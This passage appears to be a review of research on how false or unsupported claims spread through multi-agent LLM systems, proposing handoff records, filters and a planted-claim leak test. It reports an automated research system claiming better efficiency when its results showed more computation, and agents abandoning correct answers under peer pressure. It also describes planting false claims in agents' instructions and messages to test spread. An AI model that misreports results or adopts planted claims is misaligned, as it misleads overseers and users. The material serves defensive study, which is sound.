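| By copying one answer on half the questions | 68.5% | 76.1% |
| By always copying one answer | 100% | 70.0% |

When agents copy each other more, they agree more often, but their agreement is weaker evidence that the answer is correct. Three matching answers look the same whether the agents copied them or reached them independently, so a reader needs to know how the agents arrived at them.

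Adding more agents doesn't solve this. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) gives a formula for how much the share of right answers varies when agents tend to be right or wrong together. If *r* is the average correlation between two agents, the formula implies that *N* agents are worth only

$$\frac{N}{1+(N-1)\,r}$$

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, nine agents are worth 1.8, and no number of agents is worth more than two.

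#### Mistakes in common without any copying

Agents can make the same mistake without reading each other's work. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026) notes that models with the same training data, design or prompts tend to fail on the same questions. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of questions, but the right answer was often outvoted.

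Using better models may not help either. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors overlapped more among accurate models and among models from the same developer. Three railway agents that never saw each other's work could all answer "28 days" by retrieving the same passage on single tickets and misapplying it in the same way.

### Experiments in which errors spread

Xie, Zhu and colleagues tested how far one error spreads in six widely used frameworks for building multi-agent systems. In each, they planted an outdated notice about a change of data source in one agent's instructions and counted the agents that came to rely on it. In five of the six frameworks, every agent relied on it, even in some systems that had a reviewer. In the two frameworks whose agents broadcast to one another, the error spread within three message steps.

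How far an error spread also depended on where it started. In two frameworks built around a central agent, an error planted in that agent reached the whole system. When the researchers planted it in an outer agent instead, the infection rate was 9.7% in one framework and 15.9% in the other.

These results probably overstate the danger of an ordinary guess, because an agent has good reason to trust its own instructions. When the researchers inserted a false claim as a plain message, it rarely reached the final result. The main exception was one combination of framework and task, where it reached the final result in 46.7% of runs.

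Jamshidi (2026), in *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs*, followed errors over a longer exchange. Six agents, built on GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3.8-Max, answered 1,317 factual questions over five rounds and read their neighbours' answers between rounds. Jamshidi divided the rate of false, unsupported claims in the last round by the rate in the first, so a figure above 1 means that errors grew:

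| Condition | Growth in errors |
|---|---|
| No interference | 0.94 |
| Two agents make matching false claims | 1.12 |
| One agent makes false claims | 1.28 |
| The fact-checker is biased towards accepting false claims | 1.45 |

Without interference, errors shrank slightly or, according to another table in the paper, held steady at 1.00. Errors grew most when the checker was unreliable. The railway's checking agent is also unreliable when it compares a reply only with the log.

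When Jamshidi interfered with the agents, how much errors grew also depended on how the agents were connected. Errors grew by a factor of 1.18 when the agents formed a ring, 1.37 when every agent read every other agent, and 1.45 when a few well-connected agents linked the rest. Fewer connections slow the spread of a false claim, though they would presumably slow a correction too.

Jamshidi's defence gave less weight to agents with a record of errors, checked claims against outside evidence and temporarily excluded the worst agents. It reduced growth from 1.34 to 1.08 and the rate of false claims from 11.8% to 7.2%. Of these measures, checking claims against outside evidence was the most effective on its own, lowering the rate to 8.9%. Even without the defence, the team's rate was slightly lower than a single agent's 13.1%, but the team used six times as many tokens.

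### An experiment in which errors shrank

Later agents can also correct earlier ones. Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Cascade*, ran 500 chains of two or three agents on ten topics, such as photosynthesis and the Roman Empire. Each agent revised the answer after reading everything the earlier agents had written. The researchers split the answers into claims and scored them for hallucination from 0 to 1.

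In the three-agent chains, the average score fell from 0.422 to 0.272. When one agent passed a claim to the next, the receiving agent corrected or weakened it 54.6% of the time and made it worse only 7.3% of the time. But 15.2% of claims disappeared or were overcorrected, and factual accuracy fell from 78.9% to 76.9%, so some of the improvement came from the agents saying less.

Some of the drop in score may also have come from the order of the models. GPT-5.3's average score equals that of the first agents in the chains, and Llama-3-70B's equals that of the third agents, so each model seems to have kept the same position throughout. The experiment can't fully separate the benefit of another revision from that of a different model. When a single model revised its own answer, the score fell only from 0.418 to 0.371.

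A later agent can correct a mistake about photosynthesis because it probably knows the subject. It can't know the railway's refund rule in the same way, so if no agent in the chain has access to the policy documents, any correction would only replace one guess with another.

### A filter between the agents

Xie, Zhu and colleagues built a defence that leaves the agents and their connections unchanged and inspects the messages between them:

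1. Software splits each message into single claims.
2. It compares each claim with a record of confirmed claims. It passes on the claims that the record supports, and sends back those that the record contradicts, with the conflicting evidence.
3. It treats the remaining claims as uncertain. Depending on the setting, it labels them and passes them on, checks only those from influential agents, or checks them all.
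4. It adds a claim to the record only after confirming it, however many agents repeat it.

The researchers tested the filter on three frameworks, with three ways of inserting a false claim. They compared it with asking each agent to review its own output, and with two existing tools, AGrail, which screens whole messages, and a guard that restricts which agent can act next:

| Defence | Final result free of the false claim | Usable and free of the false claim | Tokens per usable result |
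|---|---|---|---|
| Each agent reviews its own output | 32% | 32% | 12,749 |
| Filter, labels uncertain claims | 89% | 88% | 21,227 |
| Filter, checks influential agents | 93% | 91% | 30,844 |
| Filter, checks every uncertain claim | 94% | 93% | 57,610 |
| AGrail | 79% | 11% | 19,902 |
| Guard on which agent acts next | 76% | 16% | 13,323 |

AGrail and the guard often kept the false claim out, but they rarely left a usable result. The version of the filter that used the fewest tokens gave most of the benefit. Checking every uncertain claim nearly tripled its token use for a gain of five percentage points.

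The filter depends on its blocking step. When the researchers removed that step but kept the checks, only 3.1% of results were free of the false claim, about the same as with no defence (2.2%). Removing instead the step that splits messages into claims lowered the full filter's rate to 40%, with large differences between runs.

The group day ticket would be a harder case, because the policy documents neither confirm nor contradict "28 days". The filter would keep the claim out of its record but could still pass it on with a label, which the next agent might ignore. The railway should therefore add a rule that blocks any reply based on an unconfirmed deadline.

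### When every agent leaves the checking to another

Agents can also overlook a missing source because none of them treats checking as its own job. Social psychologists call this *diffusion of responsibility*. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) studied it in *Aligning AI Teams* by giving the same work to a single agent and to a team of nine built on the same model. In the team, a manager divided the work among eight coders, who couldn't message one another.

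One task was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 or less per patient, but no program could do both. The researchers ran each arrangement about 30 times with each of five Claude models and measured the share of sepsis cases caught.

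The teams' programs caught fewer cases. The gap was 59 percentage points for Mythos Preview, 36 for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. On a second task, a news recommender that was supposed to limit misinformation, the gap was 3 points for Mythos Preview and 12 to 17 for the other models. A model's results on its own, or in a team on a different task, are therefore a poor predictor of how it will behave in a team.

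To find out why, the researchers had a model read the logs and record whether any agent tested the complete program, whether any noticed the harm and whether any tried to fix it. Teams of Mythos Preview agents, for example, did each of these less often than single agents. Adjusting for the three behaviours reduced the single agents' average advantage on the sepsis task from 24 points to 4, so the behaviours statistically account for 84% of it. They explained less on the news task. The model also had access to each run's outcome, which may have influenced its judgments, although it had to quote evidence for them.

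Srinivasan and colleagues then tried several changes to the team:

| Change | Effect |
|---|---|
| A group chat for all nine agents | Helped partly on the sepsis task with two models, and was unreliable overall |
| Reviews of each coder's work, by other agents or the manager | Didn't reliably close the gap, even with a focus on safety |
| One coder responsible for the safety of the whole program | Worked for three of the five models on the sepsis task and unevenly for the others |
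| A written statement of the safety requirements | Helped modestly and inconsistently |
| A safety lead and a written statement together | The most reliable, though Opus 4.6 was still 8 points short on the news task |

The safety lead could change any coder's files. At the railway, the equivalent would be one agent that must find the passage supporting the deadline, can open the documents itself and can block the reply. Srinivasan and colleagues didn't test citations and used only Claude models, so this extension of their result is reasonable but still needs testing.

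### When several agents reduce errors

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared a single agent with four kinds of team on six sets of tasks, including web research, financial analysis and programming. They used nine models and gave every arrangement the same computing budget. People often quote the paper for its finding that independent agents amplify errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times under central coordination. The last column below is calculated from the paper's average success rates:

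| Arrangement | Error amplification in the logs | Tasks solved | Failures relative to one agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 1.0 | 46.6% | 1.00 |
| Independent agents | 17.2 | 37.0% | 1.18 |
| Peers who debate | 7.8 | 47.7% | 0.98 |
| Supervisor | 4.4 | 46.3% | 1.01 |
| Supervisor, with some contact between peers | 5.1 | 45.2% | 1.03 |

The figure of 17.2 measures the extra work that coordination failures cause, which Kim and colleagues estimated from the text of the agents' logs. It doesn't mean 17 times as many wrong answers. They put the ratio of failed tasks at about 1.1 to 1.3, and the average success rates give slightly lower ratios, from 0.98 to 1.18. Debating peers solved slightly more tasks than teams with a supervisor, even though the peers' amplification figure was higher.

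Software joined the outputs of the "independent" teams without comparing them or taking a vote, so the teams' poor result is not evidence against majority voting among separate agents. In the arrangements where agents checked one another's work, factual errors fell by 22.7% on average.

The benefit depended heavily on the task. On financial analysis, where agents could study filings, news and operations separately, a supervised team scored 80.8% higher than a single agent. On a planning task whose steps depended on one another, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent. A question about one refund deadline has few parts that agents could work on separately.

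#### Debate

Debate can expose a mistake, but it can also lead an agent to abandon a right answer. *From Debate to Decision* (2026) reports that debate improves accuracy but can end in unanimous agreement on a wrong answer. *Minority Sentinel* (2026) cites work by Choi and colleagues in which debate was no more accurate than combining separate answers in the same way. In *The Cost of Consensus* (2026), identical agents did better when each corrected its own answer alone than when they debated without guidance.

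An agent may give in to its peers without being convinced by them. In *Silent Dissent* (2026), scripted peers unanimously asserted a wrong answer. The agents that went along with it still held the fact behind their original answer in their internal calculations. Hiding an agent's earlier answer from it could also change how often it gave in. For the small model Qwen3.5-4B, the rate rose from 8% to 89%. A debate is probably safer if each agent records its answer and evidence beforehand and can see them throughout.

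#### Separate searches

Several agents can be most useful when they search separately. Suppose the railway's rule does exist, under the heading "party fares", and each agent has a 60% chance of finding it, independently because they use different search terms. The chance that at least one of them finds it is

$$1 - 0.4^3 = 93.6\%$$

If the agents voted on whether a rule exists, at least two would have to find it, which has only a 64.8% chance of happening. One agent with the right passage should therefore overrule two that found nothing. An agent that reads "no rule found" in the log before it searches may stop searching too early, so each agent should finish its own search before it reads the others' results.

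#### Counting sources instead of agents

A swarm also needs a rule for what enters its shared log. *A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory* (2026) found that false claims could get in and reach the final answer whether the test for entry was agreement, consistency or the authority of the source. Reviewing the result afterwards doesn't reliably fix this. In *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026), agents that read the same feed accepted a rumour more than half the time, even after review by a judge with access to the original material.

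*Stored Is Not Supported* (2026) proposes tracing each report back to its original sources. If *R*ᵤ and *R*ᵥ are the sets of accepted original sources behind two reports, the reports count as independent only if

$$R_u \neq \varnothing, \qquad R_v \neq \varnothing \qquad\text{and}\qquad R_u \cap R_v = \varnothing$$

so each must have at least one source, and they must have none in common. The same test applies to copied web pages, which "Checking that each citation supports its claim" covers. If three railway agents all cite the clause on single tickets, they have one source between them, and it covers the wrong ticket. If they only repeat the search agent's guess, they have none.

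## Passing evidence and doubt between agents

An agent can count the sources behind a claim only if the sender includes them. A note that reads "Group day ticket: 28 days" looks the same whether its writer found a clause, misread one or guessed. People who hand work to one another face a similar problem. *Structured State Reconciliation for Human-AI Task Handover* (2026) points out that someone reading a free-form summary can't tell which statements are confirmed by system records and which come only from the previous worker's memory.

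Claims also change as agents rewrite them. *Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) passed claims through five successive agents without any record of where each claim came from. Across five models, 74.7% of outputs still matched the original claim after the first agent, and 62.7% after the fifth. A score for unsupported details rose from 0.207 to 0.311. Since about a quarter of the outputs had changed after a single rewrite, even a short chain needs a way to pass on evidence unchanged.

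### What a handoff should carry

A handoff record can pass on evidence and doubt in six fields: the claim, the source excerpt, the excerpt's identifier, the claim's status, what the agent searched, and the action it advises. Software should fill in the excerpt, identifier and searches, because it can copy them exactly. The model writes the claim, status and advice. The sample handoff in *Handoff Debt* (2026), a paper on coding agents that take over interrupted tasks, also separates facts recorded by software from the previous agent's notes.

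The status tells the next agent how it may use the claim:

| Status | Meaning | Example | What the final writer may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supported | An excerpt states the claim. | Single tickets have a 28-day deadline. | State it with the citation. |
| Inferred | The claim follows from excerpts by a step that the record spells out. | A customer who travelled on a single ticket on 1 March has until 29 March. | State it with the citation and the step. |
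| From memory | The model supplied it without an excerpt. | Many railways treat group tickets like single tickets. | Leave it out if it concerns the company's rules, and otherwise label it. |
| Not found | The search ran but produced no answer. | The deadline for group day tickets | Tell the user and escalate. |

For the refund question, the search agent would pass on this record:

| Field | Content |
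|---|---|
| Claim | Refund deadline for group day tickets: not found |
| Status | Not found |
| Excerpt | None gives the deadline. Nearest: "Customers may claim a refund on a single ticket within 28 days of the date of travel" |
| Identifier | P1, nearest source only |
| Searched | All current policy documents, for "refund deadline group day ticket", "party fares refund" and "group travel claim" |
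| Action advised | Do not give the customer a deadline. Ask the refunds team. |

The supervisor can then reply:

> I couldn't find a refund deadline for group day tickets in our policy documents. I've asked the refunds team, and they will reply by 5 p.m. tomorrow. I've also recorded that you asked today.

The record contains no guess that another agent could restate as fact, and it already has most of what the refunds team needs. The explicit advice matters because a later agent may treat a caveat alone as permission to continue, as agents did in Sun and colleagues' tests.

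An agent that searches the open web also needs a field for how independent its sources are. In the record Jiao and colleagues designed, the agent labels them as independent primary sources, a single unverified origin, circular reporting or unknown.

### Four rules for the record

**"Not found" is a valid value for every field.** If a deadline field accepts only a number, an agent that finds no deadline has to invent one. *Handoff Debt* uses "NONE OBSERVED" for an empty field, so the next agent can tell that the previous one didn't forget to fill it in.

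**No agent may raise a claim's status without new evidence.** Software can enforce this by rejecting any change to "supported" that doesn't add an identifier and an excerpt. Another agent's agreement doesn't count as new evidence. A claim built from several others should take the weakest status among them. The same rule should cover stored memory. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) warn in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* that an agent can save an uncertain guess and later retrieve it as a fact.

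**The agent that writes the final answer sees the excerpts.** Giving the supervisor excerpts instead of notes seemed to help in Hirsch and colleagues' tests, but a long task can produce more excerpts than fit in a model's input. *Semantic Context Handoff with On-Demand Evidence for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) addresses this with an archive that stores every action and its result under a step number. After the model has processed a result, software drops it from the routine handoff but keeps it in the archive, where a later agent can look it up. The archive excludes the model's own reasoning, so an agent can't later retrieve a guess as evidence.

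**Every unresolved item reaches the user or a person in charge.** Software can keep a list of items marked "not found" and hold the reply until each item appears in the reply or in an escalation. Inserting a fixed sentence about the gap is safer than asking a model to mention it. *StrokeGuard* (2026), a system for assessing possible strokes before a patient reaches hospital, fills a fixed template with each conclusion, its source and the quality of the evidence. No model rewrites this text before the clinician sees it.

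### Training agents to explain why they can't answer

These rules don't help if the search agent fails to detect that it has no answer. Small models trained for one job often try to answer anyway. In *EARS*, Xie, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained two such models at the e-commerce company Shopify to abstain and give their supervisor the reason.

Shopify's assistant answers merchants' questions about their shops. Its supervisor, built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, passes requests to smaller agents built on Qwen3-32B. One of the two agents in the study turns a merchant's conditions into a list of customers. The other writes database queries about sales and similar figures. Each learned four reasons for abstaining:

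| Reason | Problem | What the supervisor can do |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous query | The request could mean several quite different things. | Ask the merchant which one they mean. |
| Insufficient input | The request is clear but lacks a necessary detail. | Ask for that detail. |
| Missing capability | The agent can't do what the merchant wants. | Explain this and offer an alternative. |
| Misrouting | The request belongs with another agent. | Send it there. |

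The researchers made the training labels in four steps:

1. Professional annotators labelled 600 requests that the agents could handle and 602 that they should decline, and wrote down the reason for each label. Two people labelled each request, and a senior annotator settled disagreements.
2. Four language models tried to reproduce the labels. The researchers revised the models' instructions until accuracy passed a threshold, such as 80%, and stopped improving.
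3. The four models labelled requests from the live assistant. An abstention label counted only if all four chose the same reason.
4. The researchers trained the agents on 13,853 requests, 1,086 of which called for an abstention with a short explanation.

When all four models agreed, their labels were right 96.2% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. These figures are probably too high, because the researchers measured them on the examples they had used to revise the instructions. Three of the four models also recognised fewer than half of the ambiguous requests, which they often confused with requests that lacked a detail. This confusion matters little in use, because the supervisor asks the merchant a question either way. But the rule that all four must agree probably kept many ambiguous requests out of the training data.

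#### Results

The researchers compared the trained agents with agents that had no abstention training, and with the same untrained agents given the four reasons in their prompt. The table shows the share of 4,000 test requests that each version handled correctly. The last two rows cover only whether the meaning was right:

| | No abstention training | Reasons in the prompt | Trained to abstain |
|---|---|---|---|
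| All requests | 68.5% | 70.5% | 78.9% |
| Customer lists | 61.9% | 65.8% | 82.7% |
| Shop figures | 75.1% | 75.1% | 75.0% |

Nearly all the improvement came from the agent that builds customer lists. About 24% of its requests called for abstention, compared with fewer than 2% for the other agent. Most of the gain came from the human labels. Adding only the human-labeled abstention examples raised the overall rate to about 75.5%, so a smaller company could get much of the benefit without the four models.

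GPT-5 judged whether the meaning was right, but it was also one of the four models that produced the training labels, so it may have favoured answers similar to its own. A separate test with human raters is more convincing. The researchers ran the new system on 2,000 real requests from June 2026 without showing its answers to merchants, and raters judged 84% of its responses successful, compared with 71.5% for the existing system.

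When the trained agents abstained, they were right 93% of the time, but they failed to abstain in 30% of the cases where they should have. For every 100 requests that an agent should decline, it would decline 70 and send the supervisor 30 answers that look like any other. It would also decline about 5 requests that it should have answered. The supervisor therefore still has to check for evidence.

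In one case, a merchant asked for male customers between 30 and 50 years old. The system can't filter by age or gender, but the original agent searched the customers' tags for the words "male" and "30-50 years old". The search found nothing, and the assistant told the merchant there were no such customers. After training, the agent returned "Missing Capability" and explained that the filters were unavailable. The assistant passed this on and offered to filter by purchases or location instead.

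#### Cost

Training was also much cheaper than checking every request as it came in. Xie, Lu and colleagues put the cost of training at $3,293, with $2,525 for labelling and $768 for a day on eight graphics processors. At 10 million requests a month, checking each one would cost about $90,000 a month with a single model and $1.83 million with all four. Training becomes cheaper than the single checker after about 366,000 requests. The $3,293 seems to include the models' labelling but not the human annotators, and a company would have to pay part of it again whenever its agents' abilities changed.

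None of the four reasons quite fits the customer's question about the group day ticket. It is clear and complete, and it went to the right agent, but the documents don't contain the answer. The railway would need "not found" as a fifth reason, with its own training examples. It could make these by removing answers from a copy of its documents.

### A number, a sentence or an internal state

"Not found" describes a gap in the sources. An agent can also be unsure whether it has read a source correctly, and it can pass that doubt on in several ways.

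#### Stated confidence

The simplest is to ask the agent for a number. Lin and colleagues tested this by having agents estimate, at every step, the chance that they would finish the task successfully. Two models answered HotpotQA questions, which took about three steps, and two worked on simulated household tasks of up to 50 steps. The table shows the estimate minus the actual success rate, in percentage points, so a positive figure means overconfidence:

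| Model | Task | Early in the run | Late in the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | Questions | −9.6 | +28.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Questions | +24.5 | +60.8 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Household | −11.7 | +42.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Household | +30.1 | +83.2 |

All four were overconfident late in the run, although Gemini's late figure comes from only 13 estimates. This is a problem for handoffs because an agent usually passes on its result at the end.

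The agents' estimates didn't consistently predict success better than a step count. On the household tasks, a predictor using only the number of steps taken reached an AUROC of 0.755 for Qwen and 0.768 for Llama. The agents' estimates reached 0.533 and 0.293, so Llama tended to be more confident in the runs that failed. On the questions, Gemini's estimates predicted success better than the step count, even though they were far too high. Rescaling the estimates against past results corrected their average level but didn't make them better at distinguishing success from failure.

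#### A score for the whole team

Software can also calculate a number from the probabilities that a model gives to its own words. Li, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *UMAS*, do this for every message in a discussion between agents. If *c*(*t*) is the log-probability of an agent's message in round *t*, its running confidence is

$$\tilde{c}(t) = (1-w)\,\tilde{c}(t-1) + w\,c(t)$$

The weight *w* is larger when the agent was less confident than the peers whose messages it read. The team's uncertainty is the negative of the average running confidence over all messages.

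This score predicted wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.749 for Llama 4 Scout and 0.740 for GPT-4o mini across five sets of questions and two kinds of team. The best existing methods, which looked only at the final answer, reached 0.630 and 0.649. Most of the gain came from including every message, since an unweighted average reached 0.703 and 0.715.

The method needs no extra model calls, but it does need token probabilities, which many providers don't supply. Li and colleagues acknowledge that it also can't detect a mistake that all the agents make confidently.

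#### Internal states

In *LProp*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) build on their earlier work on confidence laundering. The first agent passes on a list of possible answers, each with its probability and part of the model's internal state. When new evidence arrives, a small trained network revises the probabilities.

To find out how much the internal states add, they changed what the first agent passed on and kept the questions and the new evidence the same. The table adds up their results for Qwen3-8B on four sets of questions:

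| What the second agent received | Right answers out of 2,306 |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet (the first agent's own answers) | 1,548 |
| Probabilities only | 1,625 |
| Probabilities only, with a different network | 1,676 |
| A written summary of up to 128 tokens | 1,716 |
| Probabilities and internal states | 1,751 |

The internal states gave the best result on all four sets, but the written summary achieved 83% of that improvement. The summary covered the first agent's evidence rather than its doubts, which is another reason to put excerpts in the record. The two rows for probabilities show that the receiving network's design matters as well as its input.

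As in the earlier experiments, the agents need access to the model's internals. LProp must also be trained for each model, and it can choose only from the answers on the first agent's list. For open questions, the list includes an "other" category, which can raise the measured uncertainty but can't be the final answer. If the railway's search agent listed 28, 30 and 14 days, the system would still choose one of them.

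| Way to carry doubt | What it needs | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Stated number | Any model, and past results to test it against | The source and the reason for the doubt |
| Number from token probabilities | Access to those probabilities | The same, and any error that all the agents share |
| Free text | Any model | Details and caveats, as later agents shorten it |
| Structured record | Agreed fields, and software to enforce the rules | Doubts that fit no field |
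| Internal states | An open model, training, and the same model at both ends | Anything a person could read and check |

The structured record is the best choice for the railway because it is the only option here that requires a source for each claim. A number could also help the railway decide which supported claims a person should review, once the railway has tested it on its own questions.

### Claim-level audit trails

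A handoff record covers one step, so tracing a sentence in the final reply back to its source requires linked records from every step. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) calls for audit trails of this kind in research agents.

They argue that ordinary logs aren't enough, because a log shows which searches and programs ran but not which passage supports which claim. Their main example is The AI Scientist, an automated research system. In one project it tried to reduce the computation needed to train a model. Its results showed higher accuracy but also more computation, and the system still reported better efficiency. The logs didn't show why it had treated these results as a success, and outside evaluators spent hours working through the code to find out.

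The proposed trail is a graph with three kinds of entry:

- **Sources**, each with an identifier, an address, an excerpt and the time of retrieval.
- **Reasoning steps**, each with the inference, its type and the model that made it.
- **Claims**, each with its wording and its place in the final text.

Labelled links connect the entries. A link can show that one entry supports, contradicts or refines another, or that one depends on another. Each "supports" link also has a strength between 0 and 1. Four measures then describe how easy the text is to audit:

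| Measure | Definition |
|---|---|
| Provenance coverage | Share of claims with a complete path back to a source |
| Provenance soundness | The same as citation precision |
| Contradiction transparency | Share of conflicts among the sources that the system reports |
| Audit effort | Average time an expert needs to verify a claim |

Suppose the railway's reply cites P1 for the 28-day deadline on single tickets but gives no source for the 30-day deadline on group day tickets. Coverage is 50% and soundness is 100%. If an agent then attaches P1 to the second claim, coverage rises to 100% and soundness falls to 50%. A team that tracked only coverage would think the reply had improved. Contradiction transparency counts only conflicts among the sources the agent retrieved, so it misses the conflict if the agent never finds the newer notice.

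Rasheed and colleagues want software to run these checks while the agents write and to keep unverified claims out of later steps. A check on the finished text comes too late to stop other agents from building on an error, and it can't recover links that nobody recorded. The researchers illustrate the measures with only one worked example, so the benefits and drawbacks in a working system are still unknown. The entries for reasoning steps contain the model's account of its inference, which may not be how it reached the answer.

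### Testing the system with a planted claim

A builder can find out whether all this works by planting an unsupported claim in one agent's output and counting how often it reaches the user without a warning:

1. Choose about 100 questions that the documents don't answer.
2. For each one, replace the search agent's output with a false claim in its usual format, such as "Refund deadline, group day ticket: 37 days". An unusual number is easy to trace, because neither the documents nor a model's memory is likely to supply it.
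3. Let the rest of the system run normally.
4. Sort the final replies into those that use the claim without a warning, those that mention it with a warning, those that report the gap, and those that leave out both the claim and the gap.
5. Repeat the test with true, properly cited claims. A system that blocks everything would otherwise get a perfect score.

The main result is the *leak rate*:

$$\text{leak rate} = \frac{\text{replies that use the planted claim without a warning}}{\text{runs with a planted claim}}$$

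If none of 100 runs leaks, the true rate could still be as high as 3%. The builder should plant the claim in several forms, because different safeguards should stop them:

| Planted output | What should stop it |
|---|---|
| "37 days", with no source | The software's check for an identifier |
| "37 days", citing P9, which doesn't exist | The software's list of valid identifiers |
| "Probably 37 days", marked "from memory" | The rule against using memory for company policy |
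| "37 days", citing P1 | A comparison of the claim with the excerpt |

The last form is the hardest to catch, because every field is filled in and the excerpt is genuine.

*A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) re-scored a study in which some agents had received wrong details about a trip, and found that the automatic judge had penalised agents for pointing out a colleague's mistake. The judge's instructions in *AgentCollabBench* (2026) avoid this by testing whether an agent adopts a claim, much as *From Spark to Fire* does, and they also count partial acceptance as adoption. The leak count should therefore include replies that rely on the 37 days without stating the number.

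In a swarm, the builder can also measure how the claim spreads between agents. *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) defines an adoption rate as how often an agent that disagreed with another switches to the other's answer one turn later. It calculates this rate separately for answers from the misinformed agent and answers from ordinary peers. If the two rates are similar, the agents probably give way to any disagreement, and a better check on one agent's output won't solve the problem.

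When a planted claim leaks, the builder can read the handoff records in order and find the first one where the claim's status rose without a new excerpt. That step needs repair before the builder runs the test again. The test is also worth repeating after a change of model or prompt at any step.
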